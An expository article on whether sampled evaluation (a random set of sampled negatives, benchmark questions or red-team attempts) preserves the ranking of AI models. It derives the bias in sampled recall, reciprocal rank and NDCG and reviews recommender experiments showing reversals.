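# Whether a random sample of inputs keeps the ranking of AI models: sampled evaluation in recommenders, link prediction, benchmarks and red teaming

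## Full evaluation, sampled evaluation and what it means to keep a ranking

Researchers usually compare AI models by running them on the same test cases, averaging the scores and ranking the models. Often they can't test every case, so they use a sample. A recommender system, which suggests items such as films or products, may have millions of items to sort for each user in the test, and nobody can list every prompt a language model might receive. Somewhat inaccurate scores are often acceptable if the models still come out in the right order. Whether a random sample keeps that order depends a good deal on what researchers sample.

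The best-known warning about sampled evaluation comes from research on recommenders. Researchers commonly test a recommender by ranking the item a user chose against about a hundred randomly drawn items instead of the whole catalogue. In *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, Krichene and Rendle (2022) showed that this method can put two recommenders in the wrong order, even if the evaluator repeats it without limit and averages the results.

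### Hiding an item and looking for it

Most academic tests of recommenders run offline, on logs of past behaviour. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) surveys 517 papers and describes a widely used design called leave-one-out testing. The evaluator hides one item from each user's history, either a random one or the latest, and trains the model on what remains. The model then scores every item in the catalogue (all the items it could recommend) for that user, and sorting by score produces a ranked list. The evaluator only needs to record the hidden item's position in that list, r, where r = 1 is perfect and r = 5,000 is poor. Each user is one test case, and the evaluator later averages over all the cases. Random leave-one-out accounts for 21.2% of the combinations of paper and dataset in the survey, and the version that hides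 the latest item accounts for another 14.5%.

By convention, the procedure treats all the other items as negatives, or wrong answers, though the user may well have wanted some of them and never come across them.

Link prediction has the same form. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), and the task is to fill in missing facts. *A survey of embedding models of entities and relationships* (2017) describes the standard test: the evaluator hides the head or tail of a true triple, has the model rank every entity in the graph as a candidate for the gap, and records the position of the true one. Some gaps have more than one right answer. Marie Curie worked in both physics and chemistry, so a model that ranks physics above chemistry is not wrong when chemistry is the hidden answer. The usual remedy, the "filtered" setting,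 removes the other known true answers before the ranking. In a related task, the graph grows over time and the model predicts which destination a given source will interact with next, such as which page a Wikipedia editor will turn to. In all these cases there is one right answer, a pool of n candidates and a position r, so the same arithmetic applies.

### From a position to a score

To average over test cases the evaluator needs a rule that turns r into a number. Four such rules recur in this literature. With a single right item among n they reduce to short formulas, which Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, sets out. Here they are with their values for a catalogue of 10,000 items:

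| Metric | Formula | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at k (here k = 10) | 1 if r ≤ k, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1/r | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| NDCG | 1/log₂(r + 1) | 1 | 0.631 | 0.150 |
| AUC | (n − r)/(n − 1) | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9901 |

When each test case has one right item, recall at k measures only whether that item is in the top k. It then equals the hit rate, the name many recommender papers prefer, which link-prediction papers write as hits@k. Reciprocal rank equals average precision in this setting, and its mean over all test cases is abbreviated MRR. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) falls with the logarithm of the right item's position, so it falls more gently than reciprocal rank. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is here the share of negatives that the model places below the right item.

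Recall, reciprocal rank and NDCG are top-heavy. Reciprocal rank scores position 1 twice as high as position 2, and NDCG scores it about 1.58 times as high, while differences far down the list hardly count. Designers of recommenders want this because most users look only at the first few suggestions. AUC is linear in rank, so moving an item from position 101 to 100 adds as much as moving it from 2 to 1.

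The difference is large enough to reverse a ranking even without sampling. Suppose there are two users, and model X puts their hidden items at positions 1 and 100, while model Y puts both at position 20. X wins on mean reciprocal rank, by 0.505 to 0.05, but Y wins on AUC, by 0.998 to 0.995. Both results are correct, because the two metrics measure different things. Any procedure that makes a top-heavy metric closer to linear in rank can therefore change the winner, and ranking against a few negatives makes it considerably closer to linear.

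### The shortcut

A full metric uses the position of the right item in the whole catalogue. A sampled metric uses the same formula, but with the right item's position in a smaller set. For each test case, the evaluator draws m negatives at random, adds the right item, and has the model score only these m + 1 candidates. The sampled metric usually keeps the full metric's name, so a reader who sees "recall at 10" in a table of results has to check the experimental details to learn whether it refers to the top 10 of two million items or of 101.

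Sampling raises scores steeply. An item at position 100 in a catalogue of 10,000 has 99 items above it, about 1% of the catalogue. A random draw of 99 negatives will contain just under one of those on average, so the item typically ends up at position 1 or 2. With 50 negatives, even a model that orders the candidates at random gets the right one into the top 10 about 20% of the time, against 0.1% over the full 10,000. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024), which distinguishes a "non-sampling" from a "random sampling" protocol, argues that a small random set of candidates makes high hits@10 and MRR easy to achieve in link prediction.

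Researchers sample to save computation. Catalogues in academic studies run to tens of thousands of items, and *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) reports that real ones easily reach tens of millions. Krichene and Rendle list published studies that used 100 negatives for catalogues of 4,000 to 2 million items. Sampling does save time, but the saving hardly matters in small catalogues. In *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, Yu and Ha (2026) timed one link predictor at about 0.14 milliseconds per test case with some 20 candidates and about 5 milliseconds with the full 800 to 1,000. They conclude that sampling is unnecessary at this scale, but add that their timings do not represent catalogues of a million entities.

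A sampled comparison is fair if it keeps every pair of models in the order that full evaluation gives. Sampling can change that order because it inflates a model's score by an amount that depends on where the model tends to rank the correct items in the full catalogue, and models differ in this. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling* traces the practice to recommender papers of 2008 and 2010, and for a long time the accepted defence was that sampling inflates every model's score alike. For example, *Joint Neural Collaborative Filtering for Recommender Systems* (2019) ranked each test item among 100 sampled ones, conceded that this might overestimate the performance of all algorithms, and cited earlier work for the view that the comparison "still remains fair".

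Rendle's paper appeared in December of the same year, and the version with Krichene followed in 2020. Experiments soon supported their conclusions. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) found that the order of models under sampled metrics correlated rather weakly with the exact order, and that drawing more items improved the match. Some researchers then limited their use of sampled metrics. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022), for example, used them only where it had to match the original BERT4Rec paper's numbers, and used full metrics everywhere else.

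Some recent papers still use sampled evaluation. *REPREC*, a recommender paper from July 2026, ranks each user's item against 200 negatives, half drawn uniformly and half in proportion to popularity, on the grounds that popular items are harder to tell from the right one. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Khani, Hasheminejad and colleagues, 2026) ranks the correct entity against 50 random ones to save computation. The reported order of models may be correct in both papers, but it depends on the assumption that sampling preserves the ranking, which does not hold in general.

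### Questions, prompts and attacks

Language models are usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, rather than on ranking a catalogue. Each question is a test case, and the score is the share the model gets right. MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, has about 12,000 questions, which are already a sample from a larger population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy over the larger population. The target distribution is the population the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about.

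Many developers then sample a second time, running a model on a small subset of the benchmark to save money. Unlike for a recommender with a fixed catalogue and a fixed set of users, "full evaluation" for a language model can therefore mean either the complete benchmark or the population of inputs it was drawn from. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) checks small subsets against both, using half of each benchmark to choose the subset and the other half as a fresh draw from the population.

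Red teaming is a search for prompts, or for repeated attempts with the same prompt, that make a model fail. Typically, the model fails by complying with a harmful request, such as one for help building a phishing website. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes much of this work as a kind of existence proof, in which one transcript is enough to show that a failure can happen and the red team need not measure how often it does. But teams increasingly report an attack success rate, and readers use it to rank models by safety. The rate is the share of harmful requests for which a human or automated judge decides that the tested model complied. Chouldechova and colleagues note that, despite its name, it counts requests and not individual attacks.

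A failure rate used for comparison needs a stated distribution of requests and a stated number of attempts per request, although a search for failures can do without both. If one team tries each request once and another tries each fifty times, the second team will generally report more failures for the same model.

### Three places to sample

An evaluator can sample test cases, the negatives within a test case, or the attempts within a test case. These choices affect the ranking of models very differently.

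When an evaluator samples test cases, for example 500 questions out of 12,000, each sampled question gets the same score as it would in the full evaluation. The average over the sample therefore estimates the same quantity as the full average. It may be too high or too low, but the error shrinks as the sample grows.

Sampling negatives, by contrast, changes the score of every test case. The item at position 100 moves to position 1 or 2, which raises its reciprocal rank from 0.01 to between 0.5 and 1. Testing more users does not correct this, because it only makes the average of the altered scores more precise.

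The number of attempts at a request may affect only the noise in a result, or it may change the quantity being measured. A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so the same request may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Suppose a harmful request succeeds with probability 0.1 on each independent attempt. An evaluator who records the share of attempts that succeed will get 0.1 on average, however many attempts are made, and fewer attempts only add noise. But evaluators often record whether at least one of N attempts succeeded. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − 0.1)^N, which is 0.1 for one attempt and about 0.65 for ten, so N is part of the metric's definition, as k is in recall at k.

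### Four meanings of "keeps the ranking"

Researchers who report that a sampled evaluation preserves the order of models may have any of four claims in mind.

**Consistent in expectation.** Krichene and Rendle hold the test cases fixed and call a metric consistent if, for every pair of recommenders A and B, A beats B on the full metric exactly when A beats B on the sampled metric averaged over all possible draws. The idea extends to any kind of sampling. A simple random sample of test cases is consistent for an average score because every case has the same chance of entering the sample, so the mean over all possible samples equals the full mean.

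Consistency in expectation is a weak guarantee on its own. Suppose model A answers 620 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 600, with 60 questions that only A gets right and 40 that only B gets right. If the sample is a single question, A's average lead over all possible draws is 2 percentage points, the same as on the full benchmark, so the procedure is consistent in expectation. But a single draw puts A ahead 6% of the time, puts B ahead 4% of the time, and produces a tie the other 90%.

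**Pairwise agreement.** Someone who will draw only one sample needs to know how likely that sample is to put two given models in the same order as the full evaluation. This probability depends mainly on the gap between the two models' full scores. Yauney and colleagues estimate it by grouping pairs of models with similar gaps and counting how often a small subset of questions orders the pairs in each group correctly. With 10 questions from MMLU-Pro and a gap of 2 points, none of the selection methods they tried was right more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

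A sampled metric can also agree with the full ranking on some draws without being consistent. If it reverses a pair of models in expectation, averaging over more draws of negatives drives pairwise agreement for that pair towards zero. Krichene and Rendle describe sampled metrics as estimators with high bias and low variance, and warn that the low variance can mislead evaluators, who repeat the test, get nearly the same numbers and take this as a sign that the order is right.

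**Rank correlation over a panel.** For a whole group of models the usual summary is Kendall's τ (tau). Count the pairs that the sample and the full evaluation put in opposite orders, and call them discordant. For T models without ties,

τ = 1 − 2 × (number of discordant pairs) / (T(T − 1)/2).

The value is 1 if every pair agrees and −1 if the sample turns the whole list upside down. Five models make ten pairs. If the full evaluation orders them A, B, C, D, E, some possible samples give:

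| Order in the sample | Discordant pairs | τ | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 1 | 0.8 | wrong |
| A, B, C, E, D | 1 | 0.8 | right |
| E, A, B, C, D | 4 | 0.2 | wrong |
| A, E, D, C, B | 6 | −0.2 | right |

An evaluator who wants to deploy one model may care only about whether the sample picks the right winner (the last column), and τ is a poor guide to that. Swapping the top two models lowers τ as much as swapping the bottom two, and either swap lowers it less in a larger panel. With 20 models, a single wrong pair at the very top still leaves τ at 0.99. Panels that mix strong and weak models easily reach high correlations, since most of their pairs are easy to rank. In the 10-question experiments on MMLU-Pro, Yauney and colleagues point out that a τ of, say, 0.74 does not show which comparisons the subset gets wrong, and it fails on the close ones.

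Yu and Ha compared six link predictors on four datasets, once against the full catalogue and once against 20 uniformly drawn negatives. They computed the sampled score as the exact expectation over all draws, so an unlucky draw cannot explain any disagreement. On two of the datasets, LastFM (music listening) and Wikipedia, τ at 20 negatives was 0.867, which means that one of the fifteen pairs of models was in the wrong order. On LastFM, the models in fourth and fifth place were swapped, and the sampled ranking still had the correct winner. On Wikipedia, the top two were swapped. CRAFT-R led its simpler relative CRAFT by 0.8985 to 0.8948 in sampled MRR but trailed it by 0.7101 to 0.7366 over the full catalogue.

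The harm from choosing the wrong winner is less clear. Yu and Ha trained each model three times, and the 95% interval for the sampled lead of about 0.004 includes zero, so a careful reader of the sampled scores would have called the two models tied. The interval for the full-catalogue deficit, −0.0526 to −0.0005, barely excludes zero. A developer who relied on the sampled scores would probably have ended up with an MRR 0.02 to 0.03 lower, and could not have seen this from the correlation of 0.867.

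## Why ranking against a few sampled items can reverse the order

When an evaluator ranks a correct item against a few random negatives, the only random quantity is how many of those negatives the model places above it. The distribution of that number explains why sampled metrics go wrong. Krichene and Rendle analyze this distribution in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, and most of the steps already appear in an earlier version by Rendle alone.

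### From the full position to the sampled one

Suppose a model puts the right item at position r in a catalogue of n. Of the other n − 1 items, r − 1 stand above it, so a negative drawn uniformly at random stands above it with probability

p = (r − 1)/(n − 1).

The fraction of negatives that rank above the right item, p, is 0 if the right item is in first place and 1 if it is in last place. If the evaluator draws m negatives with replacement, the draws are independent, so the number that rank above the right item, X, has a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability p. The sampled position is 1 + X. Drawing without replacement gives a hypergeometric distribution instead, but the two hardly differ for about a hundred negatives from a catalogue of 10,000.

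For an item at position 100 in a catalogue of 10,000, the probability p that a randomly sampled negative ranks above it is 99/9,999, or 1/101. Among 99 sampled negatives, the item ranks first with probability 37%, second with probability 37%, third with probability 18% and lower with probability 8%. These probabilities depend on the model and the user only through r, the item's position in the full ranking. The evaluator can therefore calculate the average sampled score for each full position and compare it with the full score.

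### What each metric turns into

**AUC.** The sampled AUC is the share of the m negatives that stand below the right item, 1 − X/m. The average of X is mp, so the expected sampled AUC is

1 − p = (n − r)/(n − 1),

which is exactly the full AUC. This holds for any number of negatives, with or without replacement. AUC is linear in the position, and the average of a linear function of X depends only on the average of X.

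**Recall at k.** The right item is in the sampled top k if at most k − 1 negatives stand above it. The expected score is the probability of that, the binomial distribution function at k − 1:

P(X ≤ k − 1) = Σ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m−i), summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

Recall at 10 over the full set of items drops from 1 to 0 between positions 10 and 11, but the sampled version declines gradually over hundreds of positions. With 99 negatives sampled from 10,000 items, an item at position 743 still counts as a top-10 hit about 80% of the time.

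*On Sampling Top-K Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2020) matches sampled recall at k to full recall at a much larger cut-off. Its simplest rule for finding that cut-off is (k − 1)(n − 1)/m + 1, which gives 910 in this case. A reported recall at 10 is then closer to full recall at 910. That may be a sensible quantity to measure, but readers are unlikely to expect it when a website has room for ten suggestions.

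**Reciprocal rank.** The expected sampled score is the average of 1/(1 + X), or

Σ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m−i) / (i + 1), summed over i from 0 to m.

Since C(m, i)/(i + 1) equals C(m + 1, i + 1)/(m + 1), each term is a binomial probability for m + 1 draws, divided by (m + 1)p. The sum covers every outcome of those m + 1 draws except the one in which no negative stands above the right item, and that outcome has probability (1 − p)^(m+1). So the expected score is

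(1 − (1 − p)^(m+1)) / ((m + 1)p),

or simply 1 if the item is in first place. For 10,000 items and 99 negatives it gives:

| Full position | Full reciprocal rank | Expected sampled reciprocal rank | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 2× |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.829 | 33× |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 64× |
| 743 | 0.0013 | 0.135 | 100× |
| 5,342 | 0.00019 | 0.019 | 100× |

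Far down the list, (1 − p)^(m+1) is practically zero and the sampled score is about 100 times the full one. If that factor were the same at every position, it would multiply every model's score alike and leave their ranking unchanged. But it shrinks towards the top of the list, where the metric is supposed to make the sharpest distinctions. Position 2 scores 50 times as much as position 100 on the full metric, but only about 1.6 times as much on the sampled one.

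Sampling more negatives helps, but slowly. Bringing (1 − p)^(m+1) below 5% takes about 300 negatives for an item at position 100 and would take about 30,000 for an item at position 2, three times as many as the catalogue holds.

### With one negative, every useful metric is AUC

The extreme case is m = 1. The right item then comes first with probability 1 − p and second with probability p. Whatever the metric, let M(1) and M(2) be the scores it gives to those two positions. The expected score is

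(1 − p)M(1) + pM(2) = M(2) + (1 − p)(M(1) − M(2)).

Since 1 − p is the full AUC, the expected score is a constant plus a multiple of AUC. The multiple is positive if the metric scores first place above second, and it stays positive after averaging over users. Expected reciprocal rank and NDCG therefore order any set of models exactly as AUC does. Recall at k, for k of 2 or more, gives both positions a score of 1, so every model gets the same score.

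As the number of sampled negatives, m, falls from the size of the catalogue to 1, a top-heavy metric gradually becomes less top-heavy, until at m = 1 it isn't top-heavy at all. Recommender evaluations usually use 50 to 200 negatives, which puts them between these two extremes.

### Three recommenders

Krichene and Rendle illustrate the problem with three invented recommenders, a catalogue of 10,000 items and five users. The recommenders put the five hidden items at these positions:

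- A: 100, 100, 100, 100, 100
- B: 40, 40, 8,437, 9,266, 4,482
- C: 212, 2, 743, 5,342, 1,548

A is mediocre for everyone. B does fairly well for two users and very badly for the other three, while C has one excellent result, at position 2. The next table gives each full score and the average sampled score over 1,000 draws of 99 negatives.

| | AUC, full → sampled | Reciprocal rank, full → sampled | NDCG, full → sampled | Recall at 10, full → sampled |
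|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 → 0.990 | 0.010 → 0.630 | 0.150 → 0.724 | 0 → 1.000 |
| B | 0.555 → 0.555 | 0.010 → 0.336 | 0.122 → 0.444 | 0 → 0.400 |
| C | 0.843 → 0.843 | 0.101 → 0.325 | 0.208 → 0.460 | 0.200 → 0.567 |

C scores ten times as high as A or B on full reciprocal rank but comes last on the sampled version, with about half of A's score. A has a perfect sampled recall at 10, even though none of its items ranks anywhere near the top 10 in the full ranking. Li and colleagues' rule accounts for this. All five of A's items are in the top 910, as are two of B's and three of C's, which would give recalls of 1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C.

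The formula for reciprocal rank gives 0.637, 0.341 and 0.326 for the three recommenders, close to the simulated averages. It also shows what happens with other numbers of negatives:

| Negatives | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.777 | 0.922 | A, C, B |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.474 | 0.653 | A, C, B |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.381 | 0.407 | A, C, B |
| 99 | 0.637 | 0.341 | 0.326 | A, B, C |
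| 200 | 0.434 | 0.282 | 0.266 | A, B, C |
| 500 | 0.200 | 0.178 | 0.223 | C, A, B |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.204 | C, then A and B level |
| Full catalogue | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.101 | C, then A and B level |

With up to 50 sampled negatives, the recommenders rank in the same order as under AUC. C does not overtake A until there are about 440 negatives, and even with 1,000 its lead is twofold instead of tenfold. Recall at 10 needs more negatives to give the correct order, about 5,000 according to Krichene and Rendle, or half the catalogue. If one researcher tested these three recommenders with 50 negatives and another used 500, they would report different winners under the same metric name, even though both had calculated it correctly.

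### Why repeating the test does not help

Repeating the test and averaging removes the noise from the draw of negatives, but not the bias, which is the difference between the expected sampled score and the full score. With 99 negatives, the bias in reciprocal rank is 0.63 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.22 for C. Sampling inflates each score by an amount that depends on the item's position, and the recommenders put their items at different positions, so the biases don't cancel when the recommenders are compared. The older defence of sampling assumed that the biases were equal and would cancel.

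The noise is small by comparison. In the simulation, the score from a single draw for the five users had a standard deviation of 0.129 for A and 0.050 for C. If the two recommenders get separate draws, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.14, while the average difference is 0.31 in the wrong direction. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.014 but doesn't change the average difference.

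Repeating the sampling makes the ranking of B and C more likely to be wrong. B's expected lead of 0.015 is much smaller than the noise in a single draw, so C often scores higher, which is the correct order. Averaged over 100 draws, B scores higher about 95% of the time.

Testing more users has the same effect as repeating the draws. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that one draw of negatives moves sampled recall far from its expected value. With 30,000 users, a deviation of 0.01 or more has a probability of at most 0.5%. They use this to argue that one draw is enough, which is true only for estimating the expected sampled score.

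### Why no other scoring rule can fix it

The three recommenders are an extreme case, but no way of scoring the sampled positions can avoid the problem for every pair of models.

Suppose again that a catalogue has 10,000 items. One model ranks every user's item at position 100. A second, all-or-nothing model ranks a share w of these items first and the rest last. How large must w be for the second model to score higher on reciprocal rank?

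| Evaluation | Share w above which the all-or-nothing model wins |
|---|---|
| Full catalogue | 1% |
| 1,000 negatives | 10% |
| 99 negatives | 63% |
| 10 negatives | 95% |
| 1 negative | 99% |

For any share between 1% and 63%, full evaluation prefers the all-or-nothing model and evaluation with 99 negatives prefers the other one.

The same comparison works for any three positions. One model has all its items at the middle position, the other has its items divided between the two outer positions, and the models tie at some split. Sampling keeps the order of every such pair only if the tie comes at the same split in the full and sampled evaluations, for any three positions. (This assumes enough users for fine divisions.) This requires the expected sampled score to be a straight-line function of the full score, a·M(r) + b, where a is positive. The evaluator could then subtract b from each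 sampled score and divide by a to get an unbiased estimator of the full score, meaning one whose average over all possible draws is exactly right. So a sampled metric can be consistent in expectation for every pair of models only if an unbiased estimator of the full metric exists.

Statisticians settled long ago when such estimators exist. Halmos (1946), in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for estimating a property of a distribution without bias from a fixed number of observations. For yes-or-no draws the answer is especially simple. Let the evaluator assign any score h(s) to each sampled position s. The expected score is then

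Σ h(i + 1) C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m−i), summed over i from 0 to m.

Every term is a polynomial in p of degree m, so the sum is a polynomial of degree at most m, whatever scores the evaluator picks. Kolmogorov proved the converse in 1950. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* states the full result, that the functions with unbiased estimators from m draws are exactly the polynomials of degree at most m. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Unbiased estimator* gives 1/p as an example of a function that has no unbiased estimator for any number of draws.

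Full AUC is 1 − p, a polynomial of degree one, so a single sampled negative is enough to estimate it without bias. Full reciprocal rank is 1/(1 + (n − 1)p), which is not a polynomial. This doesn't quite finish the argument, because Kolmogorov's result concerns every p between 0 and 1, while in a catalogue p takes only n values, one for each position, and a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through any n points.

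The degree it needs is the problem. Suppose a polynomial Q(p) of degree at most m agrees with full reciprocal rank at all n positions. Then

(1 + (n − 1)p)·Q(p) − 1

is a polynomial of degree at most m + 1 that equals zero at n values of p. It isn't zero everywhere, because at p = −1/(n − 1) it equals −1. A polynomial of degree m + 1 that isn't zero everywhere has at most m + 1 zeros, so m must be at least n − 1. The evaluator would have to draw as many negatives as the catalogue contains, which defeats the purpose.

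Recall at k gives the same bound. A smooth curve that equals 1 at the first k positions and 0 at the other n − k must turn between each pair of neighbouring positions with equal values, which makes at least n − 2 turns. A polynomial of degree m can turn at most m − 1 times, so m must be at least n − 1. Drawing without replacement does not change this bound, because the expected score is then a polynomial of degree at most m in the position r. Krichene and Rendle report the matching condition for their own estimators, which in general cannot be unbiased at every position when m + 1 is smaller than n.

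This result rules out a perfect score for each sampled position, but a better score than the usual one is still possible. A polynomial of degree 99 can approximate reciprocal rank much more closely than the usual sampled score does. The corrected metrics that Krichene and Rendle propose make use of this, but they are noisier. The result also concerns all conceivable pairs of models taken together, so sampling may well keep the order of a particular pair, and under a simple condition it must.

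### When the order is safe

One model dominates another if its full recall at K is at least as high for every cut-off K from 1 to n. A dominating model can still do worse for some users. If one model ranks two users' items at positions 5 and 300, and another ranks them at 400 and 10, the second model serves the second user better. The first model still dominates, because its positions sorted from best to worst, 5 and 300, are each better than the corresponding positions for the second model, 10 and 400.

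Li and colleagues prove that if one model dominates another, its expected sampled recall is at least as high at every k and for every number of negatives. They call this the Sampling Theorem, and *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024) restates it with the same proof. The proof also works for any metric that never scores a worse position above a better one, including all four discussed here. The proof has three steps.

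1. Sort each model's positions from best to worst and pair them off, best with best, second with second and so on. Dominance means that in every pair the dominating model's position is at least as good. (Li and colleagues obtain the same kind of pairing from Hall's marriage theorem, a result about matching two groups.)
2. In each pair, the dominating model's item therefore has a probability p₁ of losing to a random negative that is no larger than the other item's probability, p₂. Draw m random numbers between 0 and 1, and count how many are at most p₁ and how many are at most p₂. The two counts have exactly the binomial distributions that sampling produces, and the count for p₁ can never exceed the count for p₂. This device comes from Klenke and Mattner (2009), in *Stochastic ordering of classical discrete distributions*, who also treat the hypergeometric case.
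3. With the same random numbers for both items, the dominating model's sampled position is never worse, so its score is never lower. Its average over all draws is then not lower either, and this stays true when we average over the pairs.

The evaluator doesn't have to use the same random numbers for both models in the actual test. Sharing them is a way to compare two averages, which are the same however the two models' negatives are related. The only complication is ties. For example, if two models both miss the full top 10 for every user, they tie on full recall at 10, but sampling will usually separate them.

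So a reversal requires the two models' curves of full recall against K to cross. The curves for A and C do cross. C leads from K = 2 to 99 because of its one excellent result, and A leads from K = 100 until C catches up at K = 5,342, the position of C's lowest item. The curves for B and C cross twice, with C ahead at first, then B from K = 40, then C again from K = 743. The order of B and C on sampled reciprocal rank also changes twice as the number of negatives grows.

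When two models' curves cross, the choice of metric matters even on the full catalogue, though sampling won't necessarily reverse their order. Klenke and Mattner give the standard equivalence behind this, that one distribution lies wholly to one side of another exactly when every bounded increasing function has averages in the same order. If the curves cross, one model has the higher recall at some cut-off and the other has it at another, so someone who cares about the top 10 and someone who cares about the top 1,000 can reasonably disagree about which model is better. Sampling in effect shifts the evaluation from the top 10 towards the top 1,000.

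How much this matters in practice depends on how often the recall curves of real recommenders cross. Li and colleagues suggest that strict dominance may be common enough when researchers are looking for better algorithms. They point to recall curves for six algorithms on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, whose order looks much the same before and after sampling. Krichene and Rendle compared three algorithms on the same data and found both a crossing and a reversal. The two results are compatible, because a single model that is unusually good at the top of the ranking and poor further down is enough to cause a reversal.

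An evaluator who has only the sampled positions may not be able to see that the full recall curves cross. By the theorem, the full curves must cross if the expected sampled recall curves do, but they can also cross when the sampled curves do not. With 99 negatives, A's expected sampled recall is 0.37 at a cut-off of 1, against 0.22 for C, and A stays ahead at every cut-off up to 99. A therefore appears to dominate C in the sampled results, although C has ten times A's reciprocal rank on the full catalogue.

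## Recommender experiments, corrections and the case for sampling

Sampling reverses a comparison only if real recommenders differ as A and C do, with one stronger at the very top of the list and the other stronger further down. In *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, Krichene and Rendle looked for such differences in MovieLens 1M, a set of roughly one million film ratings. They hid the film that each of 6,040 users had rated most recently and compared three recommenders. X used matrix factorization, which describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and scores a film by how well its list matches the user's. Y and Z were versions of item-based collaborative filtering, which recommends films similar to those the user has already rated.

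Z was the best of the three in the top 10, but it put the hidden films of more than 1,600 users near the bottom of the catalogue. X was more even, ranking 2,310 hidden films in the top 100 and fewer than 300 in the bottom half. Y fell in between. On full recall at 10, NDCG and average precision, the order was Z, Y, X.

With 100 sampled negatives, recall at 10 ranked the models X, Y, Z, the exact reverse of their order under full evaluation. X also came first on sampled NDCG and average precision, though Z stayed ahead of Y. Only AUC kept all three in the same order. Krichene and Rendle repeated the draw 100 times and the scores barely moved, so an unlucky sample can't explain the result. A developer who used these sampled scores to choose a model for top-10 lists would have picked the worst of the three.

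### More models and more datasets

Results from three fairly simple recommenders on one dataset might be a special case. In *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation*, Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho (2021) therefore tested four neural networks that predict a user's next item from earlier ones. GRU and NARM read the sequence of items step by step, while SASRec and BERT4Rec use the transformer design common in language models. On each of five datasets, the researchers computed the hit rate at 10 over the full catalogue, with 100 uniformly drawn negatives, and with 100 negatives drawn in proportion to popularity.

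| Dataset | Best model, full | Best, uniform negatives (τ with full order) | Best, popular negatives (τ with full order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | SASRec | BERT4Rec (0.00) | BERT4Rec (−0.33) |
| Amazon Games | NARM | BERT4Rec (0.67) | BERT4Rec (0.67) |
| MovieLens 1M | GRU | SASRec (0.33) | BERT4Rec (−0.67) |
| MovieLens 20M | BERT4Rec | SASRec (0.00) | BERT4Rec (0.67) |
| Steam | BERT4Rec | BERT4Rec (0.67) | BERT4Rec (0.00) |

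Uniform sampling gave the same winner as the full catalogue on one of five datasets, and popularity sampling did so on two. Popularity sampling, the method used in the paper that introduced BERT4Rec, ranks BERT4Rec first on every dataset. Over the full catalogue, BERT4Rec comes first on two datasets and last on two. Each τ is coarse because four models make only six pairs, but the random draws added almost no noise, with a standard deviation over 20 repetitions that rounded to zero at three decimals.

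Larger samples did not reliably fix the ranking, and Dallmann and colleagues could not find a sample size that was safe across datasets. On Amazon Games, the ranking was correct at most sample sizes. On Amazon Beauty, it was still changing when the sample held almost half of the 54,542 items. The models are close together on Amazon Beauty, with full hit rates between 0.027 and 0.036.

Popularity sampling, which many researchers expected to be the more realistic test, changes the chance that a sampled negative ranks above the hidden item. That chance becomes the share of all recorded interactions that belong to the items ranked above it, whereas under uniform sampling it is the share of items ranked above it. A model that puts popular items at the top of its lists is therefore more likely to have negatives sampled from above the hidden item than a model that puts obscure items there, even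 when both give the hidden item the same rank. Sampled AUC is also no longer an unbiased estimate of full AUC, as it is under uniform sampling.

A broader study also found that popularity sampling produces rankings further from the full order. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* compared eight algorithms, from a plain popularity list to a graph neural network, in 23 product categories on Amazon. The next table gives the average Spearman correlation with the full order, which, like τ, is 1 for identical rankings.

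| Negatives | Recall at 10, uniform | Recall at 10, popular | AUC, uniform | AUC, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.695 | 0.544 | 0.764 | 0.690 |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.607 | 0.793 | 0.726 |
| 100 | 0.804 | 0.619 | 0.813 | 0.737 |

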